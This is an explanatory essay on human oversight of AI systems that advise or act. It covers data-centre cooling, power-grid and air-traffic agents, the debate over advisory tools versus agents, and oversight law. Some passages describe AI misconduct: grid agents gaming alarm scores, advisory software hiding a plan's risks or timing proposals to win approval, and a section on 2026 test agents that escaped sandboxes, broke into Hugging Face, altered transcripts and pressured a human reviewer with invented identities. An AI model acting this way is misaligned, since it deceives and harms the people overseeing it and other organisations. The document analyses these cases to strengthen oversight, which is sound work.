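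Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Before acting, the system discards actions in which it has low confidence, and both the cloud software and the local controller check the rest. The system continuously monitors itself for broken limits, and the cloud and the plant stay in constant contact. If the system breaks a limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transition to avoid abrupt changes to the equipment. The data centre's ordinary rules are ready to take over, and an operator's override always takes priority.

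This is supervised autonomy. The system's chosen settings normally take effect, so it avoids most of the problems that a human intermediary creates for a learning agent. The confidence check still limits what the system can learn, because it never tries low-confidence settings.

At launch, the system made cooling 12 per cent more energy-efficient than it had been before AI control. Over nine months, the improvement rose to about 30 per cent. Gamble and Gao credit the growing amount of data, but the weather may also have helped. The nine months covered more than one season, and Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, was impressed that the system had learnt to use winter conditions to produce colder water. Gamble and Gao's post does not compare the results with those of similar data centres that stayed under ordinary control.

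The 30 per cent saving under direct control can't be fairly compared with the roughly 40 per cent Google had earlier reported from the advisory system, so the lower figure doesn't show that direct control worked less well. Google kept the new system within a narrower range of settings, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. The baselines also differ, and Gamble and Gao don't say whether operators were already following AI advice during their baseline period. If cooling used 100 units of energy before any AI, and advice cut that to 60, a further 30 per cent cut would leave 42, while a 30 per cent cut from the original level would leave 70.

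Luo and colleagues later tried the approach outside Google's data centres. In 2022 they reported energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent at two commercial sites, which had their own equipment and baselines.

### Balancing the Swiss grid

Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's high-voltage grid, had a very similar experience. Generation and consumption must match at all times to keep the grid's frequency at 50 hertz. When they differ, the company makes up the difference with control energy, which it can buy in more than one market. Operators had all the data they needed to choose well between markets, but on busy days they had no time to analyse it.

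*Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, by Steiner, describes how Swissgrid built an advisory tool called the Optimizer. Operators hardly used it, partly because it took so long to use, so Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to help increase its use. The company then turned the tool into an autopilot, which went into service between January and May 2025. The Optimizer now predicts how much control energy the grid will need, picks the cheapest offers and activates them, while operators regularly check the results.

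Steiner writes for Swissgrid and gives no figures for the savings, so the account is better evidence about why the company gave up on advice than about how well the autopilot works. The usage rate rose because the interns had time to use the tool, which doesn't mean the experienced operators trusted it more. Estimating adherence from a log can therefore mislead.

### Learning when to call for help

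Congestion is a harder problem than balancing, because the remedy depends on how thousands of parts of the grid connect. Researchers test agents on congestion in simulation through a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2021 competition, which attracted 100 participants.

The agent runs a simulated grid by itself in five-minute steps. It sees the flow on every line, and it can connect or disconnect lines, rearrange the connections inside a substation or change the output of power stations. It can choose from more than 70,000 switching actions. A program called the opponent disconnects a line about once a day, for two to eight hours. The agent can simulate an action before taking it, but it can't see future demand or the opponent's next move. If any customer loses supply,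 the run ends.

Marot and colleagues expect people to stay in charge of real grids for the foreseeable future, so they added a second task to the 2021 edition. The agent had to warn an operator when it was about to fail and identify which of three regions the trouble would start in.

An agent could do this job perfectly by sounding the alarm all the time, so each alarm uses up part of an attention budget, α:

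- after an alarm, α falls by 1
- after a step without one, α rises by 1.5/288, up to a maximum of 3

The agent can raise an alarm only if it has at least 1 unit of its budget left. With a full budget, it can raise three alarms in a row, but then it must wait 16 hours before raising another.

A run without a blackout earns the full 100 points for alarms. If there is a blackout, the agent gets points for a warning sent d minutes earlier:

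alarm score = 100 × F × [1 − ((d − 35)/25)²]

F is 1 if the alarm named the right region and 0.67 if it didn't. The ideal warning comes 35 minutes before a blackout, which gives an operator time to study the problem. Warnings less than 10 minutes ahead are too late and those more than an hour ahead are too vague, so neither counts. (The paper's formula has no square, but its reported scores fit the version with one.) If the grid blacks out without a valid warning, the agent gets −200. The alarm score makes up 30 per cent of the total, and the cost of running the grid makes up the other 70 per cent.

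Without the budget, an agent would lose no points for an unnecessary alarm but could lose 300 for a missing one. With the budget, using an alarm now may leave none for later. Suppose an agent has one alarm left and sees an overload with a 10 per cent chance of ending in a blackout. A well-timed alarm is worth up to 0.1 × 300 = 30 points. If the agent expects a 40 per cent chance of a blackout that evening, the same alarm would be worth up to 120 points then, so the agent should save it. The best policy therefore depends on the operator's remaining attention as well as the state of the grid, and whether the same overload justifies an alarm may vary from day to day.

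The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios. The winner gave valid warnings before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up did so before four of its eight. Judging by the scores, only one of those nine warnings named the right region.

The winner also demanded less of the operator's attention than the runner-up. It sent an average of 0.63 alarms a day, compared with the runner-up's 0.78, and its attention budget was below 1 for 1.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent. It looked for sequences of up to four actions that would relieve an overload, and raised an alarm only if it found none. The runner-up reacted to overloads more readily, and in one scenario it used its last alarm more than an hour before the blackout, too early to count.

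Much of this behaviour came from rules the teams wrote, so the budget shaped the designers' choices at least as much as it shaped what the agents learnt. The runner-up, though, included a trained model that estimated whether an alarm was appropriate, which improved its alarm score by a few points.

Marot and colleagues then tested two simpler agents, one that did nothing and one that used simulation to look for remedies. They gave each the same two alarm rules and counted the valid warnings in 24 runs, all of which ended in blackouts.

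| Agent | Alarm when a line is out and another is overloaded | Alarm also when a simulated outage would cause a severe overload |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 14 | 21 |
| Looks for remedies | 10 | 13 |

The failures of an agent that does nothing are easy to predict, since any serious overload will probably end badly. A more capable agent solves the simple problems, so its remaining failures are harder to predict. Raising an alarm at every serious overload also produces unnecessary alarms when the agent is about to fix the problem. A useful alarm therefore needs a model of what the agent can handle, and that model has to change whenever the agent improves.

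In principle, an agent that predicts it will eventually fail could raise its alarm score by causing a blackout 35 minutes after an alarm, instead of keeping the grid running and failing later without a new alarm. Marot and colleagues saw no sign of this in the failed runs.

No person took part in the competition, and alarms had no effect on the simulation. In a real control room, an operator who received a good warning would try to prevent the blackout. If the operator succeeded, the log would contain an alarm followed by no failure, just as it would after a false alarm. An agent that learnt from this log might learn to treat its best warnings as false alarms, unless somebody recorded what the operator did and estimated what would have happened without that action.

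### GridOptions and its operators

*Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes a demonstration in which a competition agent advises an operator. In less than a second, the agent suggests several switching actions and shows the probable result of each. The operator picks one, and the agent receives the new state of the grid.

GridOptions, which the Dutch grid company TenneT uses in its control room, works more slowly because it plans a whole day in advance. In *GridOptions Tool*, Viebahn, Kop and colleagues explain how the first version plans for part of the 110-kilovolt network, where it can reconfigure nine substations.

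In the evening, the tool uses the next day's forecasts to quickly estimate the load on each line for every permitted layout of the grid at each time of day, both with everything working and with any one component out of service. It keeps the layouts that stay safe for long stretches. A plan for the day is a sequence of these layouts, and the tool uses a standard shortest-route method to find the sequence with the lowest combined score for line load and amount of switching. Operators may weigh these two factors differently, so the tool repeats the calculation with many sets of weights. Finally, it selects 20 to 30 plans that differ from one another and recalculates them with the simulation program that operators already use. The whole process can take about an hour.

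GridOptions doesn't learn from operators' choices in any of these steps. It calculates new plans from each set of forecasts, so it can't learn to favour plans just because operators tend to approve them. But if operators reject the same kind of plan every evening for a good reason, the tool will keep proposing it until a developer changes the settings.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested the tool with all eight of its users, all senior operators. Each worked through 11 small tasks. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the last tasks, and the other two needed help more often, but nobody failed. Trust averaged 69 out of 100. Three operators then did larger tasks and rated the tool 92 out of 100 for usability and 0 for workload.

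These are good marks for an interface, but several of the researchers work for TenneT, and they picked two of the three operators for the second part because those two had done so well in the first. The researchers never showed operators a poor recommendation, so the test couldn't reveal automation bias. It also didn't measure whether the tool led to better decisions.

A workload of 0 also seems unlikely on a difficult shift. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, observed eight TenneT operators during two half-shifts. During one congestion event that the forecast had missed, a senior operator isolated a section of the grid as a quick fix, which temporarily increased the risk. The operator then had to search several systems for the cause. The forecasts came only every one to three hours and included no reasons for the problems they predicted. Operators compared them with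 live measurements, the weather and electricity prices before deciding, because they would be responsible for the result.

That checking takes time whether or not the advice is good. When congestion was severe, operators sometimes looked only at the charts of line loads, and extra information about long-term plans got in their way. The final step also takes time. Operators initiate the switching themselves, but they first have to coordinate with staff on site, since anyone working near the equipment could be in danger.

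The outcome of a plan becomes clear only the next day, by which time the forecast may have changed. Suppose the tool proposes a new layout for noon because strong sunshine is forecast, but the morning is cloudy and an operator drops the plan. The plan may have been excellent advice the evening before. An agent that learnt from the operator's decision would need data on both the forecast used to make the plan and what the operator knew later.

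### Grading agents as trainee controllers

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by telling pilots to climb, descend or turn. Their software can predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts, but controllers work out the solution themselves. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), five decades of research have produced no system in operation that automates these decisions. The closest is ARGOS, a prototype that the European organisation Eurocontrol is developing.

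Carvell and colleagues attribute part of this to researchers simplifying the job to suit their methods. They instead adapted the first course that trainees take at NATS, the British air traffic control company. The "human in the loop" in their title refers to the instructors who watched and graded the agents. The agents controlled simulated traffic alone, so the study doesn't test how a controller and an agent would work together.

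Developers could practise on about 30 exercises from the course. For the test, each agent handled three half-hour exercises that the team had held back, as the college does with its trainees. Instructors graded each run for safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, and explained the grades in a report. A separate assessor read all the reports and gave an overall verdict on each skill. The test left out radio communication, which the agents handled through software, and human factors such as a trainee's response to mistakes.

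Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon searches for the most efficient set of safe flight paths. Neither agent learns from rewards. After the first round, the developers revised Hawk and tested it again. The table shows whether the assessor judged that each skill met the course's standard.

| Agent and test date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
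|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The written reports made it possible for the developers to revise Hawk. In January, three aircraft under its control had failed to reach the height at which they should have left the sector, and its plans seemed short-term. The developers changed its rules so that it would spot conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in advance. In August, every aircraft left at the right height. However, the second round seems to have used the same three exercises, so some of the problems the developers fixed may have been specific to those exercises.

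Both agents failed on safety even though they always kept aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, as the course's rules require. The college also expects controllers to ensure separation, which means that aircraft would stay apart even if the controller gave no further instructions. Suppose one aircraft is flying level at 20,000 feet and another needs to climb past it. A controller can first clear the second aircraft to 19,000 feet, which is safe whatever happens next. Clearing it straight to 25,000 feet and planning to turn it later might work just as well, unless the pilot is slow to respond or the radio fails. The assessor noted six failures by Hawk to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction.

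A reward based on outcomes would have missed all of this, because an agent that lost a point whenever two aircraft came too close would have had a perfect score, and the reward would not have led it to change. The instructors judged each instruction by whether it was safe when the agent gave it, much as the overseer in MONA judges a step without waiting for its result. Carvell and colleagues plan to turn such judgements into numerical rewards and to have experts check the resulting behaviour.

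This only works if instructors agree with each other. The team had at least seven instructors grade each of 19 recorded runs, some performed by trainees and some by agents. The instructors' agreement was 0.64, where 1 means that everyone ranks the runs in the same order. That is far above chance, and they were as consistent in grading agents as in grading people. But they still disagreed enough that an agent trained on one instructor's grades would pick up some of that instructor's preferences.

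### Moving from advice to action

AI4REALNET, a European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic, divides these arrangements into three modes, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues define by what the software may do. In the assisted mode, the software can gather and analyse information and perhaps suggest actions, but a person carries them out. In the joint mode, the person and the software can each observe, decide and act, so each has to track what the other is doing. The autonomous mode, which they call "full AI-based control", still has an operator.

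| System | Who executes | When the outcome is known | What improves the system | What stands in the way of more autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cooling system, 2018 | The software; operators can take over | Within minutes, from sensors | Data from the plant | Operating limits that Google kept narrow for safety |
| Swissgrid's Optimizer | The software; operators check the results | Soon after activation, from the grid's balance | Swissgrid doesn't say | Each further task needs its own automation |
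| Competition agents | The software, in simulation | At the next step, though a blackout may take longer | Simulated runs and new rules | Many failures come without a useful warning |
| GridOptions | The operator | The next day | Changes by developers | Reliability, robustness and explanations still need to be shown |
| Hawk and Falcon | The software, in simulation | During the exercise; grades come afterwards | Changes by developers after instructors' reports | Neither has met the safety standard for trainees |

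GridOptions works in the assisted mode, and the systems at Google and Swissgrid are closest to the autonomous one. The joint mode is still mostly a plan. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) sketches how GridOptions might reach it. For example, an operator could hold the layout of one substation fixed and ask the tool to replan the rest. Such a request contains much more information than a refusal because it shows which part of the plan the operator wants to change.

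The kind of help an operator needs also depends on the time available. Koster and colleagues suggest that a day ahead, when forecasts are uncertain, the operator and the tool should explore several scenarios without committing to a plan. Later, they can prepare a set of plans for different outcomes. When a line is already overloaded, the operator needs one plan quickly. The design is untested, but it fits what Koster saw in the control room.

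Leyli-abadi and colleagues want evidence that GridOptions works as an adviser before it moves to either of the other modes. That order is sensible, but an adviser is hard to evaluate when operators carry out only some of its plans. Grid companies have an advantage over hospitals here because they can calculate how current flows. After each day, TenneT could put the actual demand and generation into its simulation program and work out what each rejected plan would have done. It could then judge the tool on every plan it proposed.

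## Is a system that only suggests safer than one that acts?

Testing GridOptions as an adviser before it controls anything makes sense if an adviser can do less harm. There are good reasons to expect this, since a dispatcher can refuse a harmful proposal, a person remains responsible for each decision, and the software needs no control over the grid. Critics reply that users will soon want the system to act, and that an adviser can still do harm through people who follow its advice.

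### Tools and agents

The best-known argument for systems that only give advice concerns AI far more capable than people. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012), who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed a research organisation that hoped to make such AI safe by giving it the right goals. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, even if a hundred highly qualified people had checked the goals. He thought it would be safer to build tools that advise people instead of acting.

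In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both use a fixed set of data to calculate which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the user the action, its likely consequences and other actions that score well. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can change the settings or ignore the suggestion. Nothing instructs the program to maximise how often drivers obey, so Karnofsky saw no reason for it to trick them, though it might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong route first.

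This argument works only if programmers can separate the calculation from the action. Karnofsky believed they could do this with nearly all existing software, but it is harder to be sure about a large neural network. GPT-3 learned only to predict text, yet it could imitate agents. Gwern had considered this danger mostly theoretical, but GPT-3 did it well enough to change his mind, as he explains in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book on AI risk, argues that AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective.

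Engineers can choose not to connect a language model to any switches, so its output remains text until a person or another program acts on it. This limits what the system can do by itself. Karnofsky also argued that the text would be free of attempts to influence the reader, but the lack of a connection doesn't show that.

A system that only suggests does nothing until a dispatcher answers, and doing nothing is not always safe. When a line is about to disconnect, a late approval can be as bad as a wrong one. Dispatchers who are responsible for the outcome have a reason to check proposals, but if they don't have time, they take the blame for harm they can't prevent. Gwern describes signs that pressure of work is leading the people who oversee US military drones to approve decisions without checking them.

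### Why users might not settle for advice

Gwern's main objection is that agents will outperform tools, partly because they are faster, so people will choose agents. If software takes ten minutes to produce a plan and a dispatcher takes ten minutes to check it, making the software instant would only double the number of plans completed per hour. In high-frequency trading, a firm that waited for a person to approve each order would lose to firms that didn't.

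People can also lower the quality of decisions. Gwern describes this happening in "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves the program suggested. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because the person on the other side made a mistake, sometimes just a slip of the mouse.

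Gwern draws a similar lesson from aviation, where human error causes most accidents and it is unclear whether having a pilot makes flights safer overall. But accident counts leave out the accidents that pilots prevented. Chess is better evidence because we can directly compare a program playing alone with a human-program team, although few other jobs have such clear results.

Agents may also learn more, partly because they see more results than tools that only advise. Gwern adds that a system can learn faster if it chooses which data to study, how long to calculate and what to try next. He also gives a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can always limit itself to communicating, so it can do whatever a tool can, and it can also act when that helps.

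The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to know when not to act, and gaining that experience may involve damaging mistakes. It also doesn't address safety, and the freedom to act makes new kinds of harm possible. Many of the useful choices on Gwern's list don't require control over anything outside the program. For example, a program can decide which of last year's storms to study without controlling any breakers. A program that only advises can't disconnect a real power line to see what happens, but a good simulator partly makes up for that.

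Google and Swissgrid both moved from advice to automation after operators found that the advice took too much time. *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool that must find the best plan within its owner's resources may even recommend its own use as an agent, because it is one of those resources and possibly the most effective.

Karnofsky considered the objection that people would build agents to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone reckless enough to release an untested agent would be unlikely to slow down for a theory of safe goals, so the remedy was to stop them from releasing it. That answers the argument about rivals, but it doesn't address operators like Swissgrid's, who were busy rather than seeking power. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the shift from systems that suggest to systems that act, and air traffic control shows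 how long that delay can last.

There are also many positions between giving advice and having full control. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind pursuing a goal, and proposes thinking of it as a range of services. For instance, a grid company could let software balance supply and demand automatically while dispatchers still approved every change to the grid's layout.

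### Advice that works on the operator

Karnofsky describes a tool as predicting what will happen if somebody carries out an action. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion of his argument, pointed out that this description leaves open the possibility that the tool instead predicts what will happen if it displays a proposal.

The choice matters because predicting what will happen after a proposal is displayed includes predicting the dispatcher's response. The system can then improve its results by changing that response, either by choosing what to mention or by choosing when to display the proposal, as the grid agent described earlier did when it waited until its dispatcher was in a hurry.

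Suppose a switching plan would save 10,000 euros but leave a hospital dependent on a single line, and the designer forgot to include that risk in the reward. Dispatchers accept the plan 30 per cent of the time if the software mentions the hospital and 80 per cent of the time if it doesn't, so the average saving is 3,000 euros in the first case and 8,000 in the second. Software trained on savings will learn to leave out the hospital, even though a person must approve every plan. Gwern credits Stuart Armstrong with the general point that a summary may omit a plan's main drawback or present it in the best possible light. The experiments on human approval described earlier show that language models can learn to persuade in this way.

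Millions of people already use systems that are trained on the results of their own advice. Gwern notes that YouTube went from predicting which video a viewer would watch next to using REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm. Viewers still choose every video themselves, so by Karnofsky's outward test the system only suggests. But its training rewards it for what viewers do after seeing the suggestions.

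One response is to train the advisory system only for accuracy. Developers could reward the grid software for correctly predicting the load on each line, whatever the dispatcher decided. Hiding the hospital's situation would then not increase its reward, and the dispatcher would judge whether the saving was worth the risk.

But a warning can look false because somebody acted on it, as with the alarms in the grid competition. Suppose an overload has a 60 per cent chance of happening if nobody acts, and a dispatcher who sees a warning prevents nine overloads in ten. A warning then proves right only 6 per cent of the time. If the software forecasts no trouble, the dispatcher does nothing, and the forecast proves right 40 per cent of the time. Software rewarded for accuracy would therefore learn to forecast no trouble even when an overload is more likely than not.

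The designer can avoid this by scoring only forecasts that no dispatcher has seen, for example by running the software on old records.

Accurate advice can still cause harm when many people follow it. Suppose a main road takes 20 minutes, while a side street takes 10 minutes when empty and one minute more for every 50 cars. A navigation app correctly shows 1,000 drivers that the side street is currently faster. If they all take it, the journey takes 30 minutes. Each driver is free to refuse, but none can see what the app is showing the others. Gwern notes that people in many places, especially Los Angeles, accuse navigation apps of making traffic worse.

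Even so, the person can still block anything they recognise as wrong. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of asking an AI to prevent human suffering and getting two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases. Nobody needs training to reject the first, but an agent with the same badly chosen goal might have carried it out. Likewise, a dispatcher can refuse the plan even though the designer never thought of hospitals, but only if the dispatcher notices the hospital.

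### When approval reduces harm

A dispatcher can catch a bad plan only if they know enough to tell it from a good one, have time to study it while action can still help, and have information that doesn't come from the agent. A dispatcher who sees only the agent's summary can check whether it makes sense but not whether it is true. They can check its accuracy independently with a live measurement or a call to the repair crew.

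The number of proposals must also be manageable. At two minutes each, 1,000 proposals take more than 33 hours to check. If they all arrive in one eight-hour shift, a single dispatcher has less than 30 seconds for each.

Even under good conditions, operators reject some good proposals. In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 2 per cent are harmful. An operator who catches 60 per cent of the harmful proposals and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the good ones would block 12 harmful proposals and 49 good ones.

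| | Operator approves | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful proposals | 8 | 12 |
| 980 good proposals | 931 | 49 |

The operator prevents 12 harmful actions but blocks 49 good ones, which lowers the number of right decisions from 980 to 943 out of 1,000. By the earlier formula, which counts both kinds of mistake equally, the operator makes things worse.

But the two mistakes rarely cost the same. If a harmful action costs H and a wrong rejection costs R, approval is worthwhile when:

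12H > 49R, or H/R > 4.1

The next table gives the total cost of mistakes when R is 1.

| Cost of one harmful action | Without the operator | With the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 57 |
| 4 | 80 | 81 |
| 10 | 200 | 129 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 849 |

If rejecting a good plan costs 1,000 euros in missed savings, the operator is worth having as long as a harmful plan costs more than about 4,100 euros. A blackout costs far more than that, so the operator can be worth having in a control room. The same operator can be wasteful in a data centre, where a slightly inefficient cooling setting probably costs less.

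Checking also takes time. If the time for each check counts as a tenth of a wrong rejection, 1,000 checks add the equivalent of 100 wrong rejections, and the break-even ratio rises from 4.1 to 12.4. The ratio also rises as the agent improves. If only two of 1,000 proposals are harmful, and ignoring checking time, the operator catches an average of 1.2 of them and still blocks about 50 good ones, so a harmful action must be about 42 times as bad as a wrong rejection for review to break even.

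The calculation also gives every harmful proposal the same weight. Suppose 19 of the 20 would each cause a loss of 10 and the last a loss of 1,000, for a total of 1,190. If the operator catches 12 of the minor ones but misses the serious one, the total is still 1,119, including 49 from wrong rejections. The operator has caught 60 per cent of the errors but reduced the total loss by only 6 per cent. This could easily happen if the worst errors are also the hardest to recognise, or if the agent has learnt to make them look harmless.

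### Agents that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, several organisations reported that AI agents had reached real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. Nobody was approving the agents' actions one by one. The incidents differ in what such approval could have achieved.

The largest incident involved agents that OpenAI was testing in July. They escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

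A person who had to approve each action could probably have stopped the attack early, because some agents wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's automated reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions when it was run on some of the records afterwards. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The company already knew what had happened when it made these checks, so the results may be too optimistic.

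One person could not have kept up with the attack once it was under way. The agents sent their messages and files within about five days, and just reading them at 30 seconds each would have taken more than 580 hours. METR's reviewers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The reviewers also found that agents had made small alterations to about 7 per cent of the transcripts, so an approver who relied on such records might have been judging events that never happened.

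Approval must also come from someone with the authority to give it. According to OpenAI, one agent hesitated over an unauthorised action, then went ahead after another agent messaged it to proceed.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows why an approver needs independent information. In six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, Anthropic's models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The instructions described the test as a simulation with no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew that this was false. An approver with the same belief would have had good reason to allow an attack on what looked like an invented company. In one case, though, the model went to such lengths that Anthropic thinks a person would probably have realised the target was real.

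The oldest model continued its attack despite signs that it had reached real systems, while the newest concluded from such signs that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

In another case, human approval worked. The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes 122 test runs, and in ten of them agents took unauthorised action on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. The project required a person to approve changes, and the agent used invented identities to pressure that person, who refused. The reviewer could examine the code instead of relying on the agent's description of it. But AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

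OpenAI has since required staff to pause the activity after one of its most severe alerts, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes sense for a test, because an unnecessary pause does little harm compared with an attack on another company. On a power grid, stopping the software at the wrong moment could cause a blackout, so a grid using this rule would need a safe state to fall back on, like the one in Google's cooling system.

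## What makes human oversight of decision support effective?

The person who turned down the malicious code could read it for themselves and had the authority to refuse. Some laws on automated decisions require less, only that a person takes part, while under others it matters how heavily that person relies on the machine.

### What the law counts as a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as a website automatically refusing a loan. Companies may still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the decision.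 Article 22 doesn't cover a plan for a power grid, because such a plan isn't a decision about an individual.

The word "solely" seems to exempt any system that only advises. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the factors behind it and their weights secret, saying that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case reasoned that if only the lender decided, SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

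The Court closed the gap by ruling that the score is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties of Article 22 then fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. A company that only gives advice can therefore count as making the decision, depending on how others use the advice.

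According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court relied on the German court's description, in which a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. But agreement with the score can exaggerate reliance on it, as it can in a control room. Suppose a lender refuses 95 per cent of applicants with low scores. The earlier formula gives an adherence level of 0.93 if the lender would have refused 30 per cent of them without seeing the score, but only 0.5 if it would have refused 90 per cent anyway because of their bank statements.

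The EU is revising the GDPR, but the current text still applies. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations will start once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

California's new law on dismissals, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, sets different rules depending on how much an employer relies on an automated system (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely "solely" on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the result, and the employer can't use a result that this person finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee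 in writing that it relied primarily on the system. In a dispute, once somebody has shown that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on it or that it followed the rules. The penalty is $500 per violation.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example in which software reads timecards and flags an employee as often absent. A reviewer checks the employee's file and finds that they were on protected leave, so the employer can't act on the flag. The review works because the file contains information that the timecards don't. However, the law also lets a reviewer corroborate the result with the same data the system used, and someone who only rechecked the timecards would confirm the absences. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that another new California law, AB 1979, bars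 hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement.

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the system rather than the individual decision. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. Developers must also provide the system in a way that helps users stay aware of automation bias, particularly if the system gives recommendations.

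*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of Article 14's requirement that providers enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough to prevent that bias. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, most students still followed their adviser even though they knew it had been wrong all four times. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

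The EU AI Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person misses 40 per cent of false matches and they err independently, 16 per cent get past both. The second check adds much less if the same blurred photograph misleads both people.

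No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, applies the article from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems on the market before these dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

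Whether the Act will cover a grid tool may depend on what its developer says it is for. According to the preamble to the amendment, a system has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software meant solely to assist users or improve performance doesn't have one. A tool that prevents congestion could fit either description.

### How people approve an agent's actions

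Legal tests of oversight assume that people use their power to say no. Some of the newest figures on this come from programmers who supervise Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to fully automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share rose to more than 40 per cent by 750 sessions. The study doesn't report how often users approved individual requests, so it can't show how carefully they read them.

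A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching for problems.

That may be right, but interruptions could also increase without anyone watching more closely. In an invented example, people who approve every action interrupt in 1 per cent of turns, because they can refuse the next request instead, while people who use automatic approval interrupt in 21 per cent. If automatic approval grows from 20 to 40 per cent of turns, the overall interruption rate rises from 5 to 9 per cent, even though neither group has changed its behaviour.

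The experienced users were also unusual. The study followed accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and appeared five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Programmers who disliked the agent would have stopped using it long before that.

Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correction. Anthropic had its Claude model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 per cent, the user was supplying missing technical context or correcting the agent. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had received enough help to carry on alone. An agent that learned to avoid all interruptions would therefore also learn to avoid those from satisfied users.

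Human involvement was less common in harder work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when there was none.

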